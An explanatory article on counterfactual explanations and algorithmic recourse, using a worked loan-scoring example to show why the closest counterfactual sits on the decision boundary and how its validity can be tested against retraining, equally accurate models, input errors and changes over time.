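# Why the closest counterfactual explanation may not be usable, and how to offer several options instead

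## What a counterfactual explanation is and why the closest one lies on the decision boundary

A counterfactual explanation is a version of a person's data, altered so that an automated system would have made the opposite decision. For example, a bank might reject a loan application and tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $45,000 instead of $30,000. This explanation identifies a fact the decision depended on and how much it would have had to differ, without describing how the bank's model works internally.

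Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, argued that people should routinely receive such statements about automated decisions, whether the decision went for or against them. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The last of these aims is now called recourse, a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision by changing things within their power.

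In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) separate two questions that a refused loan applicant can ask: which profile would have received the loan, and which actions would have led to that profile. A counterfactual answers only the first, while recourse also requires an answer to the second. The great majority of the methods in their survey also answer only the first, although several works present that answer as if it were advice.

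A refused applicant usually has countless counterfactuals, so any method needs a rule for choosing among them, and the usual rule is to take the nearest. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026), the vast majority of work defines a counterfactual as the "closest" input with a different outcome, but methods differ in how they define closeness. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) collects 27 methods for a common set of tests and traces the whole family of gradient-based methods back to the 2017 article.

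### One refused loan application

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Many classifiers first compute a number, the score, and then compare it with a cut-off, the threshold. Suppose a bank's model uses three facts about an applicant: annual income in units of $10,000, card debt in units of $2,000, and years in the current job. It combines them as follows:

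score = 0.8 × income − 0.5 × debt + 0.3 × years − 2.4

The bank approves at a score of 0 or more. The applicant earns $30,000, owes $6,000 and has been in the job for one year. These values are 3, 3 and 1 in the model's units. The score is 2.4 − 1.5 + 0.3 − 2.4 = −1.2, so the bank refuses.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the score equals the threshold. If each possible applicant is a point in a space with one axis per feature, the boundary of this model is a plane with refusals on one side and approvals on the other. A more complicated model has a curved boundary, possibly in several pieces.

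To get across, the applicant has to gain 1.2 points. Changing one thing at a time, there are three ways to do it:

- Income rises by 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 units, which is $15,000, to $45,000.
- Card debt falls by 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4 units, which is $4,800, to $1,200.
- Time in the job grows by 1.2 / 0.3 = 4 years, to five.

Each of these is a counterfactual, as is any combination of them that adds at least 1.2 points. They hold only for this applicant, with the rest of the data unchanged. Another person who also earns $45,000 after one year in the job but owes $8,000 scores −0.5, so the bank refuses them. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish between a weak condition, under which the changed values reverse the decision for the person in question, and a strong one, under which they would settle the decision for anyone who had them. "With an income of $45,000 you would have got the loan" meets only the weak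 condition, so it is not the bank's general rule on income.

### How the 2017 method searches

Training a classifier means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights until its predictions fit. Wachter and colleagues turned this round. They hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's data, looking for the altered version x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, f(x′) is the score of the altered version x′, y′ is the desired score, and d is a distance between x and x′. The first term is a prediction loss, which grows as f(x′) gets further from y′. The second term grows as x′ gets further from x. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much extra distance from x is acceptable for a score closer to y′.

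The loan example shows why the weight λ matters. Let the target be a score of 0 and let the distance be the sum of the absolute changes in the model's units. Only income changes, because it raises the score most per unit. With λ at 0.5, the minimum is to change nothing and miss the target. With λ at 1, the minimum is at about $7,200 of extra income and a score of −0.625. With λ at 10, it is at about $14,200 and −0.0625, and with λ at 100, at about $14,900 and −0.00625. Whenever income changes, the shortfall is 0.625 divided by λ, so it shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the result is close enough to the target. Implementers should still run the final answer through the classifier, because a search aimed at exactly 0 that stops at λ = 100 returns data that the bank would refuse.

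Their results show how close such a search gets to its target. They trained a small neural network on a dataset about diabetes in women of Pima heritage to output a risk score between 0 and 1, then asked what would have to be different for a given woman to score 0.5. The three answers they print, including "If your 2-Hour serum insulin level was 154.3", all give a score of 0.51.

A second formulation drops the weight and minimises d(x, x′) subject to the condition that the model accepts x′. Karimi and colleagues state the closest-counterfactual problem this way. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, prefer this formulation when the model itself is accessible, because for many standard models it becomes, exactly or approximately, a convex problem, which existing solvers handle efficiently. The loss-plus-distance version has fewer requirements,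 since any optimiser that can train the classifier can usually minimise it. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a common training algorithm. They ran it from several random starting points because, on a nonlinear model, the search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

About the choice of optimiser they were relaxed. The choice of distance they considered of particular importance, and as a "sensible first choice" they proposed

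d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The distance is the sum, over all features k, of the absolute change in k divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD of income is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the population's median income. Five applicants earning $20,000, $28,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $200,000 have a median income of $30,000. The gaps are $10,000, $2,000, $0, $10,000 and $170,000, so the MAD is $10,000. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about $68,500, almost entirely because of the applicant earning $200,000. Dividing by it would make a $15,000 rise count as only about 0.2, compared with 1.5 using the MAD.

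The scaling makes features with different units comparable and counts a change as smaller when the feature varies widely across the population. Summing absolute values rather than squares tends to produce sparse answers, in which only one or two features change. If more than half the population share the same value of a feature, as often happens with a yes-or-no feature, its MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the designer has to supply another scale for it.

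### Why the closest accepted point has nothing to spare

If the score is continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the data make only small changes in the score, then the closest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary.

If the model accepts an altered version x′ with a score strictly above 0, then x′ is not the closest accepted point to the applicant's actual data x. Moving a fraction t of the way from x′ to x gives the point x′ + t(x − x′), whose distance from x is (1 − t) times that of x′. Because the score is continuous, it stays above 0 for some small t > 0, so the model also accepts this nearer point. Therefore, only an accepted point with a score of exactly 0 can be the closest.

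In the example, $20,000 of extra income gives a score of 0.4. At $18,000, the score is 0.24 and the bank still approves. The amount can fall to $15,000, where the score reaches 0 and one dollar less would lead to a refusal.

The proof also works for nonlinear models, as long as the distance shrinks in proportion as one moves straight back toward the starting point and every point along the way is possible data. The sum of absolute changes and the ordinary straight-line distance both shrink this way, with or without scaling. For a closest point to exist, the accepted region must also include its edge, as it does when approval starts "at 0 or more". If the bank required a score above 0, there would always be a slightly shorter change that also worked. Artelt and colleagues therefore assume that the model accepts points on the boundary, which they call debatable, and note that a tiny constant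 can be added to push the answer across where necessary. Artelt, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *Why Here and Not There?*, build such a constant into one of their searches from the start.

*Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) describes the same fact from the applicant's side. If a ball is centred on the applicant and its radius is the distance to the nearest boundary point, every point inside it receives the same decision as the applicant, because reaching the other decision would mean crossing the boundary. No counterfactual can therefore lie inside the ball, and finding the closest one and measuring the distance to the boundary become the same calculation. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) treats them this way for a straight boundary. For curved boundaries,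 *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard estimate, which is the remaining gap in score divided by the steepness of the score at the applicant's position. For the bank's linear model, this estimate is exact and equals 1.2 / 0.99, or about 1.21 units.

The margin of a recommended change is the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold. If the score is continuous, a closest counterfactual has a margin of zero. The bank will again refuse an applicant who reaches $44,900 instead of the recommended $45,000, and it may also refuse one who reaches $45,000 after it has retrained its model.

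### Categories, whole numbers and decision trees

Some features cannot change in small steps, so the closest counterfactual may land well above the threshold. Suppose the bank adds 1.5 points for a guarantor, which raises the applicant's score to 0.3, and the bank approves. If the distance measure counts the switch from "no" to "yes" as one unit, adding a guarantor is now the closest change, ahead of the 1.5 units of extra income. The applicant needs only four fifths of the guarantor's points, but the feature has no value between "no" and "yes". Features recorded in whole numbers behave the same way. If the bank counted only completed years in the job, a counterfactual could not add a third of a year.

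A search that treats a categorical feature as a continuous number can return values that match no category. Wachter and colleagues ran their search on records of law students in which race was coded as 0 for "white" and 1 for "black", and without constraints it returned races of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. They fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then keeping the closer result. A feature with more than two categories is usually encoded with a yes-or-no column for each category. The search then needs a constraint, written out by Karimi and colleagues, that exactly one of those columns is 1.

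Decision trees break the continuity assumption differently. A tree applies a series of tests and assigns one fixed score to everyone who reaches the same leaf, so the score jumps from leaf to leaf and may never equal the threshold. The boundary is then the surface where the decision switches. Suppose a tree first checks whether income is at least $42,000. If so, it approves when card debt is at most $5,000; if not, it approves after four years in the job. The applicant can reach approval by the first path with $12,000 more income and $1,000 less debt, 1.7 units in all, or by the second with three more years, 3 units. Ahmed and colleagues describe methods that work this way, reading off the paths from the tree's root to its leaves and satisfying the conditions along them. Gradients do not help because the score is flat almost everywhere. General-purpose solvers for logical and whole-number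 constraints can also handle such models and are guaranteed to find the optimum, but their running time can grow exponentially on large datasets or deep models.

The step-back argument also holds for the tree. It applies to any accepted point surrounded by accepted points, so the closest accepted point is at the edge of its region, here an income of exactly $42,000 and a debt of exactly $5,000. The leaf's score may be far above the threshold, so a high score from a tree doesn't show that the applicant is far from the edge. If the score is the share of past borrowers at that leaf who repaid, it could be nine in ten where the bank requires seven, and the applicant would still be one dollar away from a refusal.

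### "Closest" under which measure?

So far, "closest" has mostly meant the smallest sum of absolute changes. Other measures are equally reasonable and give different answers. In the following table, the applicant and the original three-feature model stay the same and only the measure changes.

| Distance measure | Closest accepted change | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | Income +$15,000 | 1.5 |
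| Straight-line distance | Income +$9,800, debt −$1,220, job +0.37 years | 1.21 |
| Largest change in any one feature | Income +$7,500, debt −$1,500, job +0.75 years | 0.75 |
| Number of features changed | Any of the three single changes, or a larger one | 1 |
| Sum of absolute changes, each divided by an assumed MAD of $10,000 (income), $4,000 (debt) and 3 years (job) | Debt −$4,800 | 1.2 |

When absolute changes are added up, the smallest total comes from changing only the feature that affects the score most per unit, which is income. Straight-line distance squares each change before adding, so one large change counts for more than several small ones, and the closest counterfactual spreads the change across features. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) includes a proof that the straight line from a person to their closest counterfactual meets the boundary at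 a right angle. On a flat boundary, every feature therefore moves in proportion to its weight in the score, and Artelt and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for linear classifiers. For the applicant, the squared weights add up to 0.98, so the multiplier is 1.2 / 0.98 = 1.22, and multiplying it by 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3 gives the mixture in the second row. The fourth row is an exception to the boundary result. Adding $20,000 to income changes one feature, just as adding $15,000 does, so moving back toward the boundary doesn't reduce the distance.

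Even the choice of units can determine which change is closest. The model records debt in steps of $2,000 and income in steps of $10,000. If both are recorded in steps of $10,000, the required fall in debt shrinks from 2.4 units to 0.48, while the required rise in income stays at 1.5. Paying down the card then becomes the closest change, although the bank's decisions and the applicant's life are the same. Scaling by MAD removes the dependence on units, but makes the result depend on the population. With the deviations assumed in the last row, the debt option is closest. If applicants differed more in how long they keep a job, with a MAD of four years or above, the required change in years would have a distance of at most 1.0, and the closest option would be to wait.

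The law-student experiment shows the effect on real records. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, and asked what changes would bring each of five students to an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under plain straight-line distance, with race held to one of its two permitted values, the closest counterfactual gave this student an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that ends near 4. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so a large change in grades adds little to the distance. For the same student and network, scaling each feature by its spread changed the answer to a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. The MAD-weighted sum left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

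Designers can choose from many other measures. Karimi and colleagues describe a weighted blend of the first four in the table, which lets a designer trade the number of changes against their size. They also describe a percentile-based measure, on which moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of school grades can count as harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th. Wachter and colleagues noted that philosophers have long debated how to measure the distance between possible worlds without reaching consensus, and they left the choice of measure to the particular case. Anyone who reports a closest counterfactual should therefore state the measure used, because "closest" has no definite meaning without it.

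### The case for the smallest change, and the warning that came with it

The smallest change became the standard answer for good reasons. It requires the least of the applicant, by whatever measure the designer has chosen. If the bank told this applicant to reach $55,000, the counterfactual would be true, but the target would be $10,000 higher than the bank's own rule requires. The smallest change also shows where the decision boundary is, so an applicant who can exceed the minimum knows which direction to move in. And a lender that must always give the smallest change has less room to pick whichever true counterfactual is convenient.

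A counterfactual explanation is also easy to read. Wachter and colleagues contrast the millions of parameters in a modern network with human working memory, which holds around seven items. A single sentence about income fits within that limit. Artelt, Schulz and Hammer give simplicity as the obvious reason for keeping the altered data close to the original.

Counterfactuals also disclose little. In the 2017 account, they offer "a minimal amount of information capable of altering a decision". The applicant learns one point on the boundary, nothing about other customers and very little about the formula. Lenders who object to explanations on grounds of trade secrecy or privacy could hardly be asked to disclose less.

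A person may also want a counterfactual to check their record for errors rather than to change anything. Wachter and colleagues suggest assuming that these errors are independent across features and follow a Laplace distribution, so that the probability of an error falls exponentially with its absolute size. Under that assumption, the closest counterfactual by the MAD-weighted sum is also the most probable error that would have reversed the decision, so it is the sensible place to start checking.

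These arguments are not equally strong. The error-checking argument is sound, but it concerns contesting a decision, not what the applicant should do next. The explanation is easy to read mainly because distance is measured by summing absolute changes. The closest counterfactual by straight-line distance is equally minimal, yet it requires three changes at once, including another four months in the job. The fixed rule prevents the lender from choosing the explanation directly, but the lender can still influence it by choosing the distance measure.

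Least effort is the weakest of them, because the distance between two sets of data is a poor measure of the work needed to get from one to the other. Distance is the same in both directions, but, as Karimi and colleagues observe, spending $500 is easier than saving it. The distance also depends partly on how the model was fitted. Veglianti and colleagues argue that a model that overfits its training data has a convoluted boundary that passes closer, on average, to each person, so a short route to approval can be a symptom of a poor model. Gemou and colleagues compared two models on images of handwritten digits. The models' accuracy differed by 0.01, but how often a search of fixed reach could change the prediction differed by 65 percentage points. They also point out that a short step over the boundary can end where there are few real examples of the other class. Wachter and colleagues had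 seen this danger in work on adversarial perturbations, the barely visible changes that make an image classifier fail. With a suitable distance measure, these perturbations are closest counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues concluded that it is at least as important for the altered data to come from a possible world as from a near one.

They were equally plain that a single counterfactual may rest on data that are correct and that the person cannot change before the next decision, while leaving out other data that the person could change. The loan applicant could easily be in that position. If a public pay scale fixes their salary, the closest counterfactual under the first measure requires a $15,000 raise that their employer will not give. It leaves out the $4,800 of card debt, which they might clear in a year. The law-student experiment produced a starker case. For both black students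 among the five, every counterfactual that the search returned under the three distances changed race, and the final versions read, in effect, "if your exam score were higher and you were white". These counterfactuals are useful evidence that the network's predictions depended on race, but the students could not use them as advice.

Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several diverse counterfactuals, drawn from different nearby possibilities. They thought such a set would, in many situations, be more informative than the closest counterfactual, which is ideal in theory. To produce the set, they suggested running their search from different random starts and keeping the different end points. This can work on a strongly curved model, but with the bank's linear model the problem has a single minimum, so every start leads to the same $15,000.

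## Testing whether the recommended change would still be accepted

The loan applicant gets the $15,000 raise and applies again, with nothing else in the file changed. Meanwhile, the bank has retrained its model on newer loans, and the weight on income has dropped from 0.8 to 0.75. The new score is 3.375 − 1.5 + 0.3 − 2.4 = −0.225, so the bank refuses the applicant even though they made exactly the change it recommended. Under the new model, they would have needed an income of $48,000.

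The advice was valid when the bank gave it, but even a small change in one weight could make it fail. Advice can also fail without retraining. The bank might as easily have chosen another model with the same accuracy, the applicant might fall slightly short of the target, or other facts in the file might change before the applicant reaches it. A bank can simulate each of these events before giving advice and count how often the advice would fail.

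| What goes wrong | What to change in the test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| The bank retrains its model | Train the same kind of model on later data, or on fresh samples of the old data if there are no later data | The share of old recommendations that the new model refuses |
| The bank could have used another model | Train alternatives with other settings, and keep those that match the accuracy of the current model | For each recommendation, the share of alternatives that refuse it |
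| The person lands slightly off target | Add random errors to the recommended values | The share of the altered versions that the current model refuses |
| Other features change meanwhile | Simulate the rest of the person's record for as long as the change takes | The share of simulated futures that end in a refusal |

Researchers have studied some of these problems more than others. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 methods for making counterfactuals more robust. Eighteen deal with changes to the model, nine with inexact results, five with changes in the input data and three with competing models.

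When the bank runs a recommendation through its current model, it should use the values exactly as they will appear in the letter, because rounding can turn an approval into a refusal. It should also record how many refused applicants received no recommendation. Otherwise, a method that finds no recommendation for difficult cases will look more reliable than it is.

### Landing slightly off target

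For a linear model, the score is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, x the person's data and b the constant. Let m be the margin of the recommended data x′. If the person actually arrives at x′ + e, where e lists the error in each feature, their score is m + w·e. The bank refuses them if w·e is below −m, so the failure rate is the probability that this happens.

If the errors are symmetric, so that e is exactly as likely as −e, then w·e is as likely to be negative as positive. A closest counterfactual has m = 0, so the applicant is refused half the time (ignoring the rare errors that leave the score exactly unchanged). The size of the errors doesn't change this, so an applicant who misses the target by about $10 in either direction has the same 50% risk of refusal as one who misses it by about $1,000.

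With a positive margin, the size does matter. If the errors in the features are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then w·e is also normal, with standard deviation σ‖w‖. Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This gives

failure rate = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

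In the loan model, ‖w‖ is √0.98, or about 0.99. An error of 0.2 in the model's units means $2,000 of income, $400 of debt or about ten weeks in the job. The table gives the failure rates for raises of different sizes.

| Raise | Margin | Failure rate with σ = 0.2 | Failure rate with σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| $16,000 | 0.08 | 34% | 42% |
| $18,000 | 0.24 | 11% | 27% |
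| $20,000 | 0.40 | 2% | 16% |

The quantity m/‖w‖ is the straight-line distance from the recommended data to the decision boundary, so the failure rate depends on that distance measured in standard deviations of the error. We can learn little from a margin in score points alone, because if the bank multiplied all its weights and its constant by ten, every margin would be ten times as large but every failure rate would stay the same.

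Real errors differ in size from feature to feature, so σ‖w‖ becomes the square root of the sum of wₖ²σₖ² over all features k. If only income is uncertain, with σ = $2,000, the $18,000 raise fails in about 7% of cases instead of 11%. Nonlinear models usually have no such formula, but one can simulate instead by drawing a thousand sets of errors, adding each to the recommended data and counting the refusals.

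A stricter test considers the worst error instead of the typical one. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) proves that minimum-cost recourse is fragile to arbitrarily small uncertainty in the applicant's features. In a linear model, the worst error of length r points straight back toward the boundary and lowers the score by r‖w‖, so a recommendation withstands every error up to that length only if its margin is at least r‖w‖. Minimum-cost recourse has a margin of zero, so an arbitrarily small error can reverse the approval. This test requires only a limit on the size of the errors, not their distribution, and it suits a lender that wants to promise approval. The simulated failure rate is more useful for comparing recommendations.

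The uncertainty in that proof concerns the person's starting features, so the wording of the advice matters. Suppose the bank had $30,000 on file but the applicant really earned $29,500. If they follow the advice to "earn $15,000 more", they will earn $44,500 and be refused, whereas "reach an income of $45,000" still works despite the error. Stating a target does not help with errors in features that the advice doesn't change. If the applicant's card debt was really $6,400, they will fall short by 0.1 points with either wording.

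### Retraining on new data

The 50% result also applies to retraining if the new model is as likely to move in a person's favour as against them. But each update moves the boundary for everyone at once, so the recommendations that ended on the boundary all fail if it shifts against applicants and all remain valid if it shifts in their favour. We should therefore expect extreme failure rates, and early experiments found them.

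Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, trained a model on one dataset, computed recommendations for everyone it classified unfavourably, and trained a second model of the same type, with the same settings, on a changed dataset. They then counted how many of the old recommendations the second model rejected. They used three pairs of datasets:

- bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, with more than 8,000 records each
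- student records from Jordan and Kuwait, with 129 and 122 records
- the German credit dataset, a standard collection of loan records, and a corrected version of it, with 900 records each

The following table has their invalidation rates for counterfactuals found with the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues.

| Model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | Students, Jordan to Kuwait | German credit, corrected |
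|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 66.0% | 3.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76.5% | 36.8% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.5% | 57.1% | 23.7% |
| Small neural network | 91.4% | 50% | No recommendations found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30.3% | 0% |

Recommendations can fail even when a model's accuracy improves. On the bail data, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 94% to 95.4%, yet 98% of its recommendations failed. No type of model did well on all three datasets. The random forest did well on the bail data but badly on the other two. Changing the search method did not consistently improve the results. Rawal and colleagues also ran an integer-programming method by Ustun, Spangher and Liu, which restricts each feature to a set of permitted values. With the support vector machine, its failure rate was 3% instead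 of 100% on the bail data, but 100% instead of 0% on the credit data. They could run a method that took account of causal relations between features only on the credit data, where none of its recommendations failed with logistic regression but 96% failed with a random forest.

The bail data are more than four decades old and the student samples are tiny, so these percentages should not be used to predict what will happen at a bank today. They do show that the share of recommendations still accepted after an update can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A lender has to measure this share because it cannot be inferred from the new model's accuracy or the type of model. The simplest way is to run recommendations made before a past update through the updated model. Jiang and colleagues call the surviving share "validity after retraining" and describe several variants, including training on different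 portions of the original data or from different starting values. These variants are a useful control. If a tenth of the recommendations fail after retraining on the same data, a similar failure rate after an update is no evidence that borrowers have changed.

A low invalidation rate after one update may mean only that the boundary happened to move in a direction that kept the recommendations valid. In a simulation with two features, Rawal and colleagues shifted the average of both features between the two datasets. Shifts in one direction left the recommendations valid, while larger shifts in the other direction invalidated more of them. Testing against several past updates, including some that made the model stricter, gives a better idea of the risk.

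Their theory assumes that once the search for a counterfactual crosses the boundary, it has the same chance of stopping at each step, so the distance by which it overshoots follows an exponential distribution with rate ρ. If a linear boundary then moves against applicants by a distance δ, the share of recommendations invalidated is 1 − exp(−ρδ). A shift as large as the average overshoot, 1/ρ, invalidates 63% of them. A search that finds the exact closest counterfactual doesn't overshoot, so any shift against applicants invalidates all of its recommendations.

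Rawal and colleagues conclude that recommendations requiring less effort are more likely to fail. They assume that two recommendations have, on average, the same distance to cover before the boundary, so any extra effort goes into distance beyond it. This holds when comparing a $15,000 raise with a $20,000 raise, because the larger raise still scores 0.15 after the income weight drops. It does not hold for every pair of options. Waiting four more years in the job takes 4 units of effort, compared with 1.5 for the $15,000 raise, but its margin is also zero, and the new model refuses it with a score of −0.15. Extra effort protects the applicant only if it takes them further past the boundary. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) soon introduced the first method to search for such protection against model shifts.

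### Using another model that is equally accurate

Even without new data, the bank could have ended up with a different model. Predictive multiplicity is the existence of several equally accurate models that decide some individuals differently. Suppose that a second model has the same accuracy on the bank's past loans and computes

score = 0.6 × income − 0.7 × debt + 0.3 × years − 1.2

For the applicant's present data, this model also gives −1.2, the same score and so the same refusal. With an income of $45,000, the second model gives −0.3, which is still a refusal. If the applicant instead pays off $4,800 of card debt, it gives 0.48, which is an approval. A bank that tested only its current model would see no difference between the two recommendations, since both bring the applicant exactly to that model's threshold.

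Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested how well recommendations carry over between models. They used two consumer credit datasets, one with 10 features and the other with 23 features and 8,291 records. For each model used to generate recommendations, they collected other models with error rates within 0.05 of its own and counted how often these gave the recommended data the same decision. They tested this among linear models, among random forests, and between the two kinds.

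They mainly compared minimal changes with changes that lead to well-populated regions, where many real people have similar data. To find minimal changes, they used two methods, including the integer-programming method that Rawal and colleagues used. To find changes that lead to well-populated regions, they used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records into a few numbers and rebuild realistic records from them. The autoencoder's recommendations carried over better in every setting and for almost all models, apart from a slightly worse result when moving from random forests to linear models on the larger set of features. These recommendations also required larger changes, measured by how far each feature had to move through the population's percentiles.

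For example, one 36-year-old applicant in the data had three payments that were 30–59 days late, none 60–89 days late and four more than 90 days late. One minimal method recommended 2.77 payments that were 30–59 days late and −0.13 real-estate loans. The integer-programming method recommended one fewer payment that was 30–59 days late, but two more that were 60–89 days late. The autoencoder recommended no late payments and a slightly higher income. Almost any sensible credit model would accept that record, which is presumably why the recommendation still works under a different model. However, the applicant may not be able to erase late payments from their history.

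The definition of "equally accurate" was loose. A bank would hardly consider a model that makes five more mistakes per hundred loans equal to its own, and a looser definition leads to more disagreement. The tolerance should match the largest difference in accuracy that the bank would ignore.

More recent work confirms that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their counterfactuals. Gemou and colleagues kept a pretrained network fixed and retrained only its last layer from different random starting values. With BERT, a language model, on film reviews, accuracy stayed the same to two decimals, while the share of cases in which a limited search could change the prediction varied by 33 percentage points. In the largest case, a combination of image and text models, this share varied by 59 points and accuracy by two. They measured whether a search could find a counterfactual, not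 whether an existing one stayed valid, so these figures are not failure rates. But the results show how much the position of the decision boundary can depend on chance in training.

The number of alternative models limits what the test can prove. If 20 independently trained models all accept a recommendation, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed. An average of 5% could mean that everyone has a 5% risk, or that one person in twenty has received advice that nearly every alternative model would reject. Only the failure rate for each recommendation distinguishes these cases.

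### Changes in the rest of the file

The rest of an applicant's record changes while they wait for a raise, and sometimes it changes because they followed the advice. If the applicant moves to a new employer to earn $45,000, their time in the job falls from one year to zero, and their score under the current model is −0.3. If they stay and get the raise two years later with the same card debt, the extra time adds 0.6 points and the bank approves comfortably. The simulation therefore has to include both the side effects of the recommended change and the passage of time.

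A steady decline in the score eventually uses up any fixed margin. Say the applicant's card debt grows by $200 a month, which lowers the score by 0.05 points. Each month in the job adds 0.025, so the net loss is 0.025 a month. A $20,000 raise gives a margin of 0.4, which would last 16 months before the bank refused the applicant.

*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) proves this more generally. For any fixed tolerance that a designer builds into a recommendation, some combination of trend and delay will invalidate the recommendation. If the process that generates people's data is stationary, meaning roughly that its average and variability stay the same over time, the best recommendation for a group of similar people remains the best. Otherwise, it can depend on when they act. The paper also proves that nobody can compute the best future change for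 a single person exactly unless that person's data develop without randomness. The result of this test should therefore be the share of simulated futures in which the recommended change would still be accepted, not a yes or no.

The experiments simulated 10,000 people over 100 time steps with trends of different strengths. The researchers trained a neural network on data from the start, left it unchanged, and computed recommendations for 250 people it had refused. The methods they tested already protected against errors of a fixed size, but more recommendations had failed by step 50 when the trend was stronger. A method that used a forecast of people's future data did better. The researchers knew the causal relations between the simulated features and how they would develop, but a lender will have to estimate both.

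De Toni and colleagues object to having applicants ask for new advice when they are ready to reapply, because the new advice will also take time to follow. If someone spends three years on a degree and is then told to earn 10% more, that advice could also be out of date by the time they have followed it.

They also define an invalidation rate as the expected absolute change in the score between two dates. A lender shouldn't use it as a failure rate, because improvements raise it as much as deteriorations do. Their bound on the rate still helps identify the cause of a change, because it has one part for the change in the model's weights and another for the change in the person's data. Repeating the simulation with the old model and then the new one separates the two.

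### Why distance from the boundary is not enough

For a linear model with random errors, distance from the boundary determines the failure rate. More complicated models can have a high score at one point and a low score nearby. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier findings that, for complex nonlinear models, a high score alone may not make a counterfactual robust. One measure in their survey therefore samples points around the counterfactual and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores. The counterfactual does well if the mean is high and the standard deviation is low.

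Local data support, meaning how many real cases lie near a given point or how near they are, also matters. A model learns from examples, so where it has seen few, its decision is closer to a guess. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argue that classifiers tend to be less reliable in sparse regions, especially close to the boundary. They also point out a danger that none of the tests above would detect: the bank may approve the loan as promised, but if the model was wrong about people with such data, the applicant may be unable to repay it.

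One of their illustrations shows four possible counterfactuals for the same person. The closest is in a sparse region. Another is far beyond the decision boundary but also in a sparse region, so it is less secure than its large margin suggests. The other two are in dense regions, but only one can be reached from the person's position through other dense regions, and they recommend that one.

FACE, their algorithm for finding such a counterfactual, treats each person in the training data as a point in a network. It proceeds as follows:

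1. It connects two people if their data are close enough and the step between them is permitted. A step that lowers someone's age, for example, is not.
2. It gives each connection a length, which is the distance between the two people multiplied by a factor that grows as the data become sparser. In their experiments, this factor was the negative logarithm of the estimated density halfway between them.
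3. It selects as possible targets all the people whose score and local density exceed chosen minimums.
4. It finds the target with the shortest total path from the applicant.

With this measure, a detour can be shorter than the direct route. Two steps of length 1 through regions with a density of 0.5 count as a total length of 1.4, while a single step of length 1.8 through a region with a density of 0.05 counts as 5.4.

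If the minimums are strict, the algorithm may find no counterfactual, and as the designer relaxes them, it begins to return poor ones. Poyiadzi and colleagues saw both problems on an artificial dataset. In their other test, the algorithm turned a handwritten zero into an eight through a series of intermediate images. Neither test involved retraining the model, so they illustrate the idea but don't show that its recommendations last longer.

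*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) uses a different criterion, under which a counterfactual is justified if a continuous path connects it to a real, correctly classified example of the desired class without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that the model accepts but that contains no such example. The study found that common methods risk producing unjustified counterfactuals. A simple check is to draw a straight line from the recommended data to the data of a past borrower whom the model accepted and who repaid, then run points along the line through the model. If the model accepts them all, this is good evidence of a connection. If it refuses some, a curved path may still connect the two, so the bank should try other borrowers before rejecting the recommendation.

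The results of Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that data support makes recommendations last, at least across models of similar accuracy. Rawal and colleagues found that the integer-programming method, which they classed as one that respects the data, lost up to 100% of its recommendations. Pawelczyk and colleagues had better reason to class it as a minimal method, because it keeps each feature within a reasonable range but doesn't ensure that the combination ever occurs, as the applicant with two extra late payments shows. Its failures are therefore weak evidence against data support in the stricter sense.

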